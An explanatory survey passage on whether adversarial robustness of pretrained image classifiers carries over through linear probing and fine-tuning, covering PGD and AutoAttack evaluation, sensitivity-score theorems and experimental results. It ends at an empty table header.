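# How much adversarial robustness survives linear probing and full fine-tuning

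## Robust backbones, ways of adapting them, and how surviving robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone has slightly altered its input to make it fail. Ordinary image classifiers lack it. One can label 95% of its test photographs correctly and then mislabel all of them after an attacker makes changes that a person would barely notice. Adversarial training, which means training on images altered in this way, partly fixes the problem, but it is slow and works poorly on small datasets. Anyone with limited resources therefore has good reason to start from a robust model that someone else has trained. Adapting a trained model to a new task is called transfer learning.

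Someone with a few thousand labelled photographs of crop diseases might download a network adversarially trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and retrain some or all of it on their own unaltered photographs. If the resulting model classifies leaves well, does it still resist adversarial attacks?

Robust backbones are easy to get. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) released its models publicly, and *RobustBench*, a public benchmark and library, gives access to more than 80. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four existing ImageNet models and another 17 from RobustBench. Attackers can download the same files. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that they will, and that images crafted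 against a public network can fool models built on it, even after fine-tuning.

Researchers are still studying whether robustness can carry over to unseen tasks without more adversarial training. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports that it can, for a simplified transformer on synthetic data, with weights that stay fixed after pretraining. Adapting an image network does change weights, and whether robustness survives then depends on which ones change and, to an awkward degree, on how robustness is measured.

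### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image x + δ that a model misclassifies even though δ is tiny and the model classifies x correctly. The usual convention for "tiny" is that no pixel value changes by more than ε, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. On a colour scale of 0 to 255, a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every value at once by up to 8 in either direction.

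Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which is high when the network is confidently wrong. In the inner maximization, an attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The trainer then handles the outer minimization by looking for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so adversarial training approximates the solution for each batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed batch.

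The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works like this:

1. Pick a random starting perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts here, not its size.
4. Clip any part of δ that now exceeds the budget back into the range from −ε to ε. (This is the "projection".)
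5. Return to step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the clipping,

$$\delta^{i+1} = \Pi\big(\delta^{i} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{i}, y))\big)$$

PGD-20 means PGD with 20 iterations. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical training recipe of seven steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. Four steps can reach the edge of the budget from the original image, which leaves three to adjust the perturbation. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full size ε.

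*Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah et al., 2019) compares an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The ordinary network classified 95.01% of clean test images correctly and 0.00% of images perturbed by PGD-20 at 8/255. The adversarially trained network classified 87.25% and 45.84% correctly. So a "robust" model in this literature is often one that an attacker can still fool about half the time, and that is several points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary model.

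Adversarial training during adaptation also takes a lot of computing time. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) timed 40 passes over Caltech256, a dataset of object photographs, with a Swin transformer. Retraining the whole network took 2.26 hours on clean images and 13.50 hours on images perturbed by a seven-step PGD attack. Retraining only the final classifier took 0.71 hours on clean images and 11.98 hours with PGD. Nearly all the extra time goes into making the perturbations, so training fewer weights saves little of it. If robustness survived adaptation on clean images, users could avoid this extra computation.

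### PGD scores and AutoAttack

PGD may fail to fool a model on an image because no allowed perturbation would, or because it missed one that would. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues argued that this bound is fairly tight. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the losses it reached clustered closely, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better.

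PGD overestimated the robustness of many later defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to ordinary PGD's fixed step size, which suits some models and not others, and to its usual cross-entropy loss. If a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 could therefore make it appear robust to PGD without changing any of its decisions.

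Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same procedure with a different loss, which does not depend on the scale of the class scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches at random, based only on the model's output scores.

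An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, because attacks with similar overall success rates can succeed on different images. One CIFAR-10 model appeared to have 79.67% robust accuracy under the first attack alone, but the full set reduced this to 40.22%.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13. The most relevant results are probably those for plain adversarial training, where the differences are smaller. Robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, and from 33.38% to 27.6% for an ImageNet model at 4/255. Much of the evidence about transfer uses only PGD, so it is sensible to subtract a few points from the reported robust accuracies by default.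 The overestimate could be larger for a network fine-tuned on clean images, since such training pushes probabilities towards 1, where cross-entropy PGD is weakest.

AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One entry on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that evaluators adapted to its defence.

### Backbone, head, and which weights move

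A classifier of the kind at issue has two parts:

$$f(x) = W\,g_\theta(x)$$

The backbone g, with weights θ, contains every layer below the last. It turns an image into a list of numbers called the representation. The head W is a matrix with one row per class, and the score for class j is the product of row j with the representation. This notation follows *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022). The original head has 1,000 rows for ImageNet's classes, whereas the leaf model might need six, so every method starts by replacing the head. The methods differ in whether and how they change θ, whose pretrained value is θ₀ in the table.

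| Method | Head W | Backbone weights θ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | trained | all stay at θ₀ |
| Partial fine-tuning | trained | the last few blocks move; earlier ones stay at θ₀ |
| Full fine-tuning | trained | all move, starting from θ₀ |
| LP-FT | trained alone first, then together with θ | all stay at θ₀ in the first stage and move in the second |

The first three are really points on one scale. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, define transfer as training the last k of a network's L layers: k = 1 is linear probing and k = L is full fine-tuning. The amount of freedom at the two ends is very different. When Shafahi and colleagues trained a new head for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 on a ResNet-50 backbone, they had about 2048 × 100 weights to adjust, and the head could not even fit its training data completely. Full fine-tuning makes millions of weights available, which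 is the main reason people like it: it usually wins on clean accuracy, and did so on all twelve target datasets that Salman and colleagues tried. (They write "fixed-feature" and "full-network" transfer for linear probing and full fine-tuning.)

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed LP-FT in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* to handle distribution shift, where test images come from a different source than the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs. In full fine-tuning, a random new head produces large errors at first, and correcting them changes the backbone. Training the head first reduces these errors, so the backbone changes less. Whether LP-FT also helps against adversarial perturbations has to be tested separately.

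Parameter-efficient methods train a small set of weights spread through the network. These may be only the bias terms, small added modules (adapters), low-rank corrections to the weight matrices (LoRA), or extra learned inputs (prompts). Most of these methods leave the old weights unchanged but still change the representation, because the new parts alter the activations that pass through the old ones. Of all the methods here, only linear probing guarantees that g(x) is the same after adaptation as before, and only if the batch normalisation layers are also held fixed. These layers keep running averages of their inputs, which common software updates during training unless the user switches that off.

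### Why the test uses clean target data

Suppose the leaf model turns out to be 50% robust. If its maker fine-tuned it on adversarially perturbed leaf images, we can learn little from this figure about the downloaded backbone, because adversarial fine-tuning itself creates robustness on the target task. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) applies this method to backbones that were never robust, so any resulting robustness must be new. With a robust backbone, the figure combines inherited and new robustness, and it alone doesn't show how much of each it contains.

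Fine-tuning on clean images removes most of the ambiguity about whether robustness was inherited from the backbone or acquired during adaptation. Shafahi and colleagues trained their target models only on natural images for this reason. Hua and colleagues ran both clean and adversarial fine-tuning from the same robust backbone. They treated the robustness left after the clean run as inherited and the adversarial run's gain over it as newly acquired. *BIRD* (2025), a more recent method for transferring robustness, uses linear probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT on clean data as baselines. Clean adaptation is useful here for measuring inherited robustness, but Zhao and Bagchi state plainly that high robustness on the target task still requires adversarial fine-tuning.

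Measuring how much robustness survives adaptation requires a baseline, and the obvious one is the same adaptation applied to an ordinary backbone. At large perturbation budgets, this baseline is close to zero. In the frozen-backbone experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, models built on ordinary backbones never scored above 0.05% under PGD-20 at 5/255 or 8/255. At small budgets, the baseline can be higher. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ordinary vision transformer on Caltech256 and attacked it at 1/255. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% after some 400 training steps, then fell to about 10% by the end, even though the backbone had no adversarial pretraining. A robust accuracy of 10% at 1/255 may therefore not be inherited from the backbone's pretraining, whereas the same accuracy at 8/255 would be.

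### Four measures that can disagree

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. The drop is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, and the ratio is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Leaving an image unchanged is always within the budget, so any image the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation is also classified correctly when unmodified. The ratio is therefore the fraction of the model's correct answers that an attacker cannot make wrong.

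Two invented models show how far the measures can pull apart:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 42% | 28 points | 0.60 |
| Model B | 94% | 45% | 49 points | 0.48 |

Out of 1,000 images, A classifies 700 correctly but misclassifies 280 of those under attack, leaving 420 correct. B classifies 940 correctly and loses 490, leaving 450. A is more robust by both drop and ratio, but B is more accurate both with and without an attack, so there seems to be little reason to deploy A. A's smaller loss is relevant to how much robustness the backbone has kept, but not to which model to use.

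The drop and the ratio can also make a poor classifier look robust. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always answers "cat" has 10% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy, so its drop is zero and its ratio is 1. Neither figure means much without the two accuracies.

Some studies add their own measures. To compare datasets of unequal difficulty, Hua and colleagues subtract full fine-tuning's score from linear probing's score on each dataset, then divide the result by full fine-tuning's score. Li and colleagues test the model repeatedly during training, keep the results that no other result beat on both accuracies, and report the area under the curve they form. A method can therefore score well for a good balance it reached during training, even if the finished model has lost it.

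### Conditions to check before comparing numbers

Measured robustness depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Nern and colleagues attacked a single linear-probed CIFAR-10 model at three budgets, and its accuracy under attack was 42.2% at 8/255, 18.4% at 16/255 and 6.6% at 24/255. The same paper tests models with an ImageNet backbone at 1/255, so differences between its two sets of results cannot be attributed to the backbone alone. Notation also makes budgets harder to compare. Several papers write ε = 8 for 8/255, but for the robust models of Salman and colleagues, ε = 3 limits the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel, so it is in a different unit.

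The papers also differ in how many attack steps they use. Hua et al. evaluate with PGD-10, Li et al. with PGD-15, Shafahi et al. and Nern et al. with PGD-20, and Chen et al. with PGD-100. More steps usually make the attack stronger, but they add little once the loss has levelled off, and a fixed step size can limit the attack even over many steps.

Input resolution is the condition that readers most easily miss. Backbones trained on ImageNet expect images a couple of hundred pixels across, so researchers enlarge CIFAR-10's 32×32 pictures before feeding them in. At 256×256, each original pixel has become a block of 64. An attack on the enlarged image can change all 64 separately, which gives it far more room than the original picture offered. It was these blocks that led Nern and colleagues to cut the budget to 1/255 for their ImageNet backbone. They also repeated the linear-probing experiment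 with less enlargement:

| CIFAR-10 images enlarged to | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256×256 | 92% | 16% | 0.17 |
| 128×128 | 86% | 57% | 0.66 |
| 64×64 | 64% | 48% | 0.75 |

Robust accuracy ranges from 16% to 57% across the rows, even though every row uses the same pretrained backbone, images and method. Each of the three measures also gives a different winner. From the first row alone, a reader would conclude that linear probing had lost nearly all the robustness.

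The source model's own robustness also limits how much can transfer. The robust ImageNet network of Shafahi and colleagues reached 59.05% clean accuracy and only about 27% under PGD-20 at 5/255. A target model that scored 20% at that budget would look weak next to a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially from scratch, yet it would have kept a good part of its source's robustness. The comparison is rough, since ten classes are easier to tell apart than a thousand and the same backbone should score higher on them. Still, robust accuracy on the target task is very hard to interpret if the paper does not report the source model's robust accuracy on its own task, at the same budget and under the same attack.

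## What theory guarantees when only a linear head is trained

A linear head receives only an image's representation, so an attacker must move the representation to change the head's answer. How far the representation can move depends only on the backbone, which linear probing doesn't change.

In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018), Garg, Sharan and colleagues suggested first finding features that perturbations barely change, then learning a robust model on top of them. Nern and colleagues developed this idea into two theorems about linear heads on pretrained networks, which they presented at NeurIPS 2023. Both theorems hold regardless of how the backbone was pretrained.

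### The adversarial sensitivity score

Take an image x, search for the allowed perturbation δ that moves its representation g(x) furthest, and record the length of that move. The adversarial sensitivity score S is the average of these lengths over n images:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\ \|g_\theta(x_i+\delta)-g_\theta(x_i)\|_2$$

The subscript 2 denotes Euclidean length. The formula doesn't involve labels or the head, so the maker of the leaf classifier could compute S from unlabelled leaf photographs before training the head.

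A low score doesn't make a backbone useful. A network that outputs the same vector for every image scores a perfect zero and can't classify anything. (This is why Garg and colleagues also required their features to vary substantially across the dataset.)

### Theorem 1: how much an attack can raise the loss

Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the model's average loss on clean images and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ for its average loss when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation of each image. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

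$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}-\mathcal{L}\ \le\ L_\alpha(W)\,C_1\,S\ +\ C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

- $L_\alpha(W)$ is the size of the head's weights. The subscript α stands for the norm that measures changes in the class scores. For cross-entropy, $L_\alpha(W)$ is the length of the longest row of W.
- $C_1$ is the loss's Lipschitz constant, meaning the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the class scores.
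- $C_2$ is the largest value the loss can take.
- ρ is the chance that the n images are unrepresentative enough for the bound to fail.

For cross-entropy, $C_1$ is 2. The loss depends only on the gaps between the correct class's score and the others. If no score changes by more than t, each gap changes by at most 2t, as when the correct score falls by t and the others rise by t. The loss therefore also changes by at most 2t.

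The proof has four steps:

1. Let $D_i$ be the attacked loss on image i minus its clean loss. The attacker may always leave the image alone, so $D_i$ is at least zero, and it is at most $C_2$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far the average of the $D_i$ can stray from its true value. This gives the square-root term.
2. By the definition of a Lipschitz constant, $D_i$ is at most $C_1$ times the change in the class scores.
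3. Each class score is a row of W multiplied by the representation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change in that score is at most the row's length times the length of the representation's move.
4. The perturbation that raises the loss most may not be the one that moves the representation most, but it can't move the representation any further than that one does. Putting the maximum in its place and averaging over images gives S.

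The square-root term is usually small, about $0.014\,C_2$ for 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality requires a classifier that is fixed independently of the sample, so the images should not be the ones used to train the head. For their experiments, Nern and colleagues use a version without this term. It holds exactly for any given set of images and bounds the average rise in loss on them by $L_\alpha(W)\,C_1\,S$.

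### Theorem 2: when a prediction cannot change

A rise in loss need not change any answer, so Theorem 1 doesn't directly limit the fall in accuracy. Theorem 2 deals with individual predictions. Let y be the class that the model predicts for x. For each rival class j, let $m_j$ be the gap between y's score and j's score, and let $d_j$ be the length of $W_y-W_j$, the difference between the two classes' rows of the head. No allowed perturbation changes the prediction if every one of them satisfies

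$$\|g_\theta(x+\delta)-g_\theta(x)\|_2\ <\ \min_{j\neq y}\ \frac{m_j}{d_j}$$

The formula comes from comparing class y with each rival class j. The gap between their scores is $(W_y-W_j)$ multiplied by the representation. If the representation moves by a vector v, the gap changes by $(W_y-W_j)\cdot v$, which by Cauchy–Schwarz is at most $d_j$ times the length of v. Class y stays ahead of j if that product is smaller than the original gap. The formula takes the minimum over j because y must stay ahead of every rival.

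Suppose the predicted class scores 4, its rival scores 1, and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2. The threshold is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. If the representation moves by 1.2, the gap between the scores shrinks by at most 2.4, from 3 to no less than 0.6, so the prediction doesn't change. A move of 1.8 could shrink the gap by 3.6 and flip the prediction, but only if its direction is close to the one that most favors the rival. At 60 degrees to that direction, the gap shrinks by only 1.8 and the prediction stays the same, even though the theorem no longer guarantees it.

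The class with the second-highest score doesn't always have the lowest threshold. If we add a third class with a score of 2 and a weight vector at distance 1 from the winner's, its threshold is (4 − 2)/1 = 2, so the rival with a score of 1 still sets the limit.

The threshold is the distance from the representation to the nearest decision boundary. Multiplying every weight in the head by 1,000 can make a network look robust to PGD, but it multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by 1,000, so the threshold stays at 1.5. The theorem's guarantee applies to whatever class the model predicts, even if that class is wrong.

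### How tight the two results are

Nern and colleagues trained linear heads on two robust backbones from RobustBench, one pretrained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. Their target datasets were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests and streets). The attack budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and 1/255 for the ImageNet one.

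For the move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the score is 0.98, the longest row of the head has length 4.4, and the cross-entropy constant is 2. The loss can therefore rise by at most 0.98 × 4.4 × 2 ≈ 8.6, and the measured rise is 0.74. The same multiplication gives the other bounds below.

| Backbone and target | Largest rise in loss that the bound allows | Measured rise | Images meeting Theorem 2's condition | Robust accuracy |
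|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8.6 | 0.74 | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 19.4 | 0.80 | 10.1% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 6.5 | 0.47 | 26.3% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 59.7 | 4.14 | 0.1% | 16% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 212.8 | 9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 7.7 | 0.14 | 56.2% | 85.3% |

The bound is never violated, but it is 12 to 55 times too large, which makes it nearly useless as a guarantee. For example, the CIFAR-10 head on the CIFAR-100 backbone has a clean loss of 0.82, and the bound allows that loss to rise by 8.6. At that level, the head would typically give the correct class a probability below 0.01%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

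The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case at every step. The constant of 2 applies to a model that is confidently wrong, but the loss of a confidently correct model barely responds to small changes in its scores. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is tight only when the representation moves exactly along a row of W, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given row. Finally, the attack that moves the representation furthest may have little effect on the loss.

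Theorem 2 does better. It accounts for about two thirds of the images that withstand the attack in the transfer from ImageNet to Intel Image, and about a third in the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. But it can also account for almost none of them. When Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images only to 128×128 for the ImageNet backbone, 57% of images withstood the attack but only 0.2% met the theorem's condition.

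Images that meet the condition sit well inside their decision regions, so they might also resist stronger attacks. Nern and colleagues argue that most of them do, because robust accuracy at twice the budget (18.4% for CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-100 backbone) exceeds the share of images that meet the condition at the original budget. This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two percentages could cover different images.

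### Why these figures are not formal certificates

Both theorems use the largest possible change in the representation, which Nern and colleagues could only estimate. They ran 20 steps of PGD to maximize the change in the representation instead of the loss, and chose the step size that produced the highest scores. The result is a lower bound on the true score.

This hardly matters in practice for Theorem 1, which has so much slack, but it matters more for Theorem 2. An image whose representation moves by 1.4 under PGD appears safe if the threshold is 1.5, but a better attack might move it by 1.6. In the experiments, every image that met the condition also withstood PGD on the classifier. This supports the algebra but is little evidence about better attacks, because the same type of attack produced both measurements. The counts also vary somewhat, as Nern and colleagues give both 13.4% and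 11.3% for the same CIFAR-10 setting, and both 10.1% and 4.6% for Fashion-MNIST.

A formal certificate needs a proven upper limit on how far a perturbation of the image can move the representation. If a backbone provably never stretches distances by more than a factor of 3, and the prediction can't change until the representation has moved by at least 1.5, then no perturbation of the image shorter than 0.5 can change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relationship between margins and Lipschitz constants to certify whole networks, years before Nern and colleagues applied similar algebra to the head alone. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to have a known Lipschitz constant, gives the certified distance for a network with constant L as the score margin divided by $L\sqrt{2}$. A large margin is therefore not evidence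 of robustness unless L is known and small.

Ordinary adversarially trained backbones come with no such constant. Randomised smoothing can provide one without retraining, by averaging a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) scales a pretrained encoder's outputs to length 1 and then smooths them, which gives a proven limit on how fast the smoothed representation can change as the input changes. The guarantee covers the smoothed encoder, not the original one.

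### Using the score before transfer

The score is more useful for predicting robustness than for guaranteeing it. Nern and colleagues computed it on each backbone's pretraining dataset and on the target datasets, then compared it with how much an attack raised the linear-probed model's loss.

| Backbone | Images | Score | Clean loss | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 1.27 | 1.38 | 1.64 |
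| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 0.22 | 4.36 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0.36 | 9.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 2.71 | 3.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.45 | 1.25 |

On the ImageNet backbone, the score is much lower for the dataset where robustness transfers well than for the two where it doesn't, and it can be computed before training a head. Intel Image scores about twice as high as ImageNet, and most of the robustness transfers. CIFAR-10 scores 12 times as high as ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST 42 times, and linear probing keeps little robustness on CIFAR-10 and none on Fashion-MNIST. Nern and colleagues recommend comparing the scores of the target and pretraining images, and expecting robustness to transfer if the target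 images score about as low but not if they score much higher.

Sensitivity scores are only comparable within one backbone, because multiplying every representation by 10 and dividing the head's weights by 10 raises the sensitivity score tenfold without changing any class score. Even within a backbone, the sensitivity score predicts large differences better than small ones. On the CIFAR-100 backbone, for example, CIFAR-10 has a slightly lower sensitivity score than CIFAR-100, but its loss rises more under attack.

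One explanation for a high score is that the target images look unlike the pretraining images. Nern and colleagues tested this by corrupting CIFAR-100 images and training new heads on the CIFAR-100 backbone, which changes the look of the images but keeps the classes and the backbone the same. The strongest zoom blur raised the score from 0.835 to 1.195 and lowered robust accuracy from 46.8% to 35.5%, while clean accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 63.9%. The strongest Gaussian noise had a smaller effect, raising the score to 0.949 and lowering robust accuracy to 40.9%. So fairly mild changes in the look of the images can reduce robust accuracy noticeably more than clean accuracy, and in these tests the score rose when robust accuracy fell.

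The score is a worse guide when image size changes. Reducing CIFAR-10 images from 256×256 to 64×64 on the ImageNet backbone roughly halved the score, from 15.7 to 8.2, but cut the rise in loss under attack about ninefold, from 4.14 to 0.45. At 128×128 the score was still 12.7, ten times ImageNet's own, even though most images withstood the attack. A high score is a good reason to measure robustness after linear probing, but it isn't enough to rule out a backbone without that measurement.

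Nern and colleagues isolated the effect of adversarial pretraining in a much smaller experiment on dSprites, a set of computer-generated images of simple shapes. They trained a small network to predict each shape's orientation, then froze it and trained linear heads to predict orientation, scale and position. At 16/255, the adversarially pretrained backbone had a score of 2.29, the ordinary one 23.80, and an untrained random network 29.25. The rise in error, divided by the head's size, was at most 0.10 on each of the four tasks for the adversarially pretrained backbone and at least 1.20 for the other two. The ordinary and random backbones differed less clearly, since the random one had the higher score but a smaller rise in error on two of the tasks.

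### What shrinking the head's weights changes

Since the bound in Theorem 1 is proportional to the size of the head, penalising large weights should lower it. Nern and colleagues repeated their linear probing with an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. On the CIFAR-100 backbone with CIFAR-10 as the target, the longest row of the head shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, the bound on the rise in loss fell from 8.6 to about 4.1, and the measured rise fell from 0.74 to 0.46. The measured rise also fell in four of the other five combinations. In the fifth, Intel Image on the ImageNet backbone, it stayed at 0.14, where it had little room to fall. The sensitivity score didn't change, because the penalty affects only the head.

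Nern and colleagues take this as support for regularising the head, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they report changes in loss here, not in robust accuracy. Halving all of a head's weights makes its probabilities less extreme and can shrink the rise in loss under attack, but it changes none of the head's decisions on clean or attacked images and none of the thresholds in Theorem 2. To protect predictions, regularisation has to change the directions of the weight vectors, not only their lengths. It may well do so, but these results don't establish that.

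### Once the backbone moves

The inequalities don't depend on how the weights were trained, so they also hold for a fully fine-tuned model if the score is recomputed with the new backbone. But they can't give a useful guarantee before full fine-tuning, because neither theorem limits how much training can increase the backbone's sensitivity. Full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised the CIFAR-100 backbone's score from 0.98 to 8.93, and Nern and colleagues found that the score before transfer did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning. The theorems also don't cover a nonlinear head, for which the longest row of W no longer limits how strongly the class scores react.

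### Later theory

*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang et al., 2025) extends the first kind of bound beyond linear heads. It bounds the rise in loss by a Lipschitz constant times the average distance the representation moves, then bounds that distance by the adversarial contrastive loss. This loss is low when an encoder gives an image and its perturbed copy similar representations and gives other images different ones. It can be minimised without labels, so it can be used as a training objective as well as a measurement. The more general bound has a much larger constant, which contains a factor of $e^M$, where M is the largest loss the model can incur. For M = 10 that factor is about 22,000, while the comparable constant for a linear head is 2.

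Liu and colleagues then trained a small robust auto-encoder to clean up images before they reach a frozen, non-robust backbone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 1.19% to 40.31%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.56% to 79.31%. This fits the claim that a stable representation makes a robust classifier, but the robustness was not inherited, since it came from adversarial training on the target images. These figures are suspect because the reported accuracy is much higher under AutoAttack (66.05%) than under PGD-20, even though AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack.

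Two papers connect robustness on the target task to the pretraining objective. *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) proves that an encoder with a low adversarial loss in unsupervised pretraining can support a robust classifier on the labelled task. *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning* (2023) bounds the adversarial loss by the ordinary supervised loss plus a measure of how differently clean and perturbed images are distributed in the representation. Nern and colleagues take the backbone's sensitivity as given, and these results help explain why some kinds of pretraining make it small.

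Other theoretical work examines how much data robust transfer needs. *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (2021) studies tasks that share a set of linear features, and gives conditions under which adversarial training on the source tasks recovers those features better and so lowers the error on the target task. *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2024) proves similar guarantees for much more general representations. The representation is learned from data pooled across many source tasks, so the target task needs only enough data to learn the head.

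Watkins and colleagues make two assumptions that don't fit clean linear probing of a downloaded backbone. They assume that the head is trained adversarially on the target task and that images in every task come from the same distribution. The second assumption rules out the kind of shift that accompanied the loss of robustness on the ImageNet backbone. *Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Transfer Learning* (Wang and Arora, 2024) analyses learning that starts from pretrained models, which is closer to fine-tuning, but its learning rule is also adversarial.

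The strongest result for adaptation on clean data is an October 2026 theorem about in-context learning, where a model learns a task from labelled examples in its input. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* proves that a deep enough linear transformer, adversarially pretrained on many tasks, approaches the lowest robust error any classifier could reach on a new task. The excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of clean examples. Ordinary pretraining can't achieve this even with unlimited data.

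The reason also shows a weakness of linear probing. In this setting the two classes have means μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier for clean data weights the inputs by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and the best robust one by $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where τ grows with the attacker's budget. For example, if one feature has mean 2 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, the clean classifier gives them weights of 2 and 10. A typical example scores 2 × 2 + 10 × 0.1 = 5. Most of that comes from the first feature, but the weight on the second is so large that an attacker can turn the score negative by shifting that feature by a little over 0.5. With τ = 1, which corresponds to a perturbation of length about 1, the weights become 1 and 0.1, and the attacker needs a perturbation of length about 2. A linear head trained on clean data would learn the fragile weights,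 because nothing in its training penalises them. The adversarially pretrained transformer has the correction built into its fixed weights and applies it to each new task.

It can do so because the tasks all have the same μ and Σ and differ only by a rotation, so the right correction is the same for every task. Even then, the adversarially pretrained model can be less accurate on clean data than an ordinary model, no matter how many examples it gets, and it needs more examples to come equally close to its own best possible error.

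## How much robustness a new classifier inherits from a frozen backbone

Training a linear head on clean images does not penalize fragile weights, so only experiments can show how much robustness remains. Shafahi and colleagues ran the basic experiment (ICLR 2020). They took an adversarially trained network, replaced its final layer, and trained only the new layer on unaltered images from a different dataset. They then did the same with an ordinarily trained network, so any difference in robustness must come from the backbone.

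The CIFAR backbones were Wide ResNets, a type of convolutional network, attacked at ε = 8/255. The ImageNet backbones were ResNet-50s, attacked at only 5/255 because robust ImageNet models can't withstand perturbations as large as CIFAR models can. The last column shows how a network of the same design does when adversarially trained on the target dataset itself.

| Source and target | Ordinary backbone, clean / PGD-20 | Robust backbone, clean / PGD-20 | Adversarially trained on the target, PGD-20 |
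|---|---|---|---|
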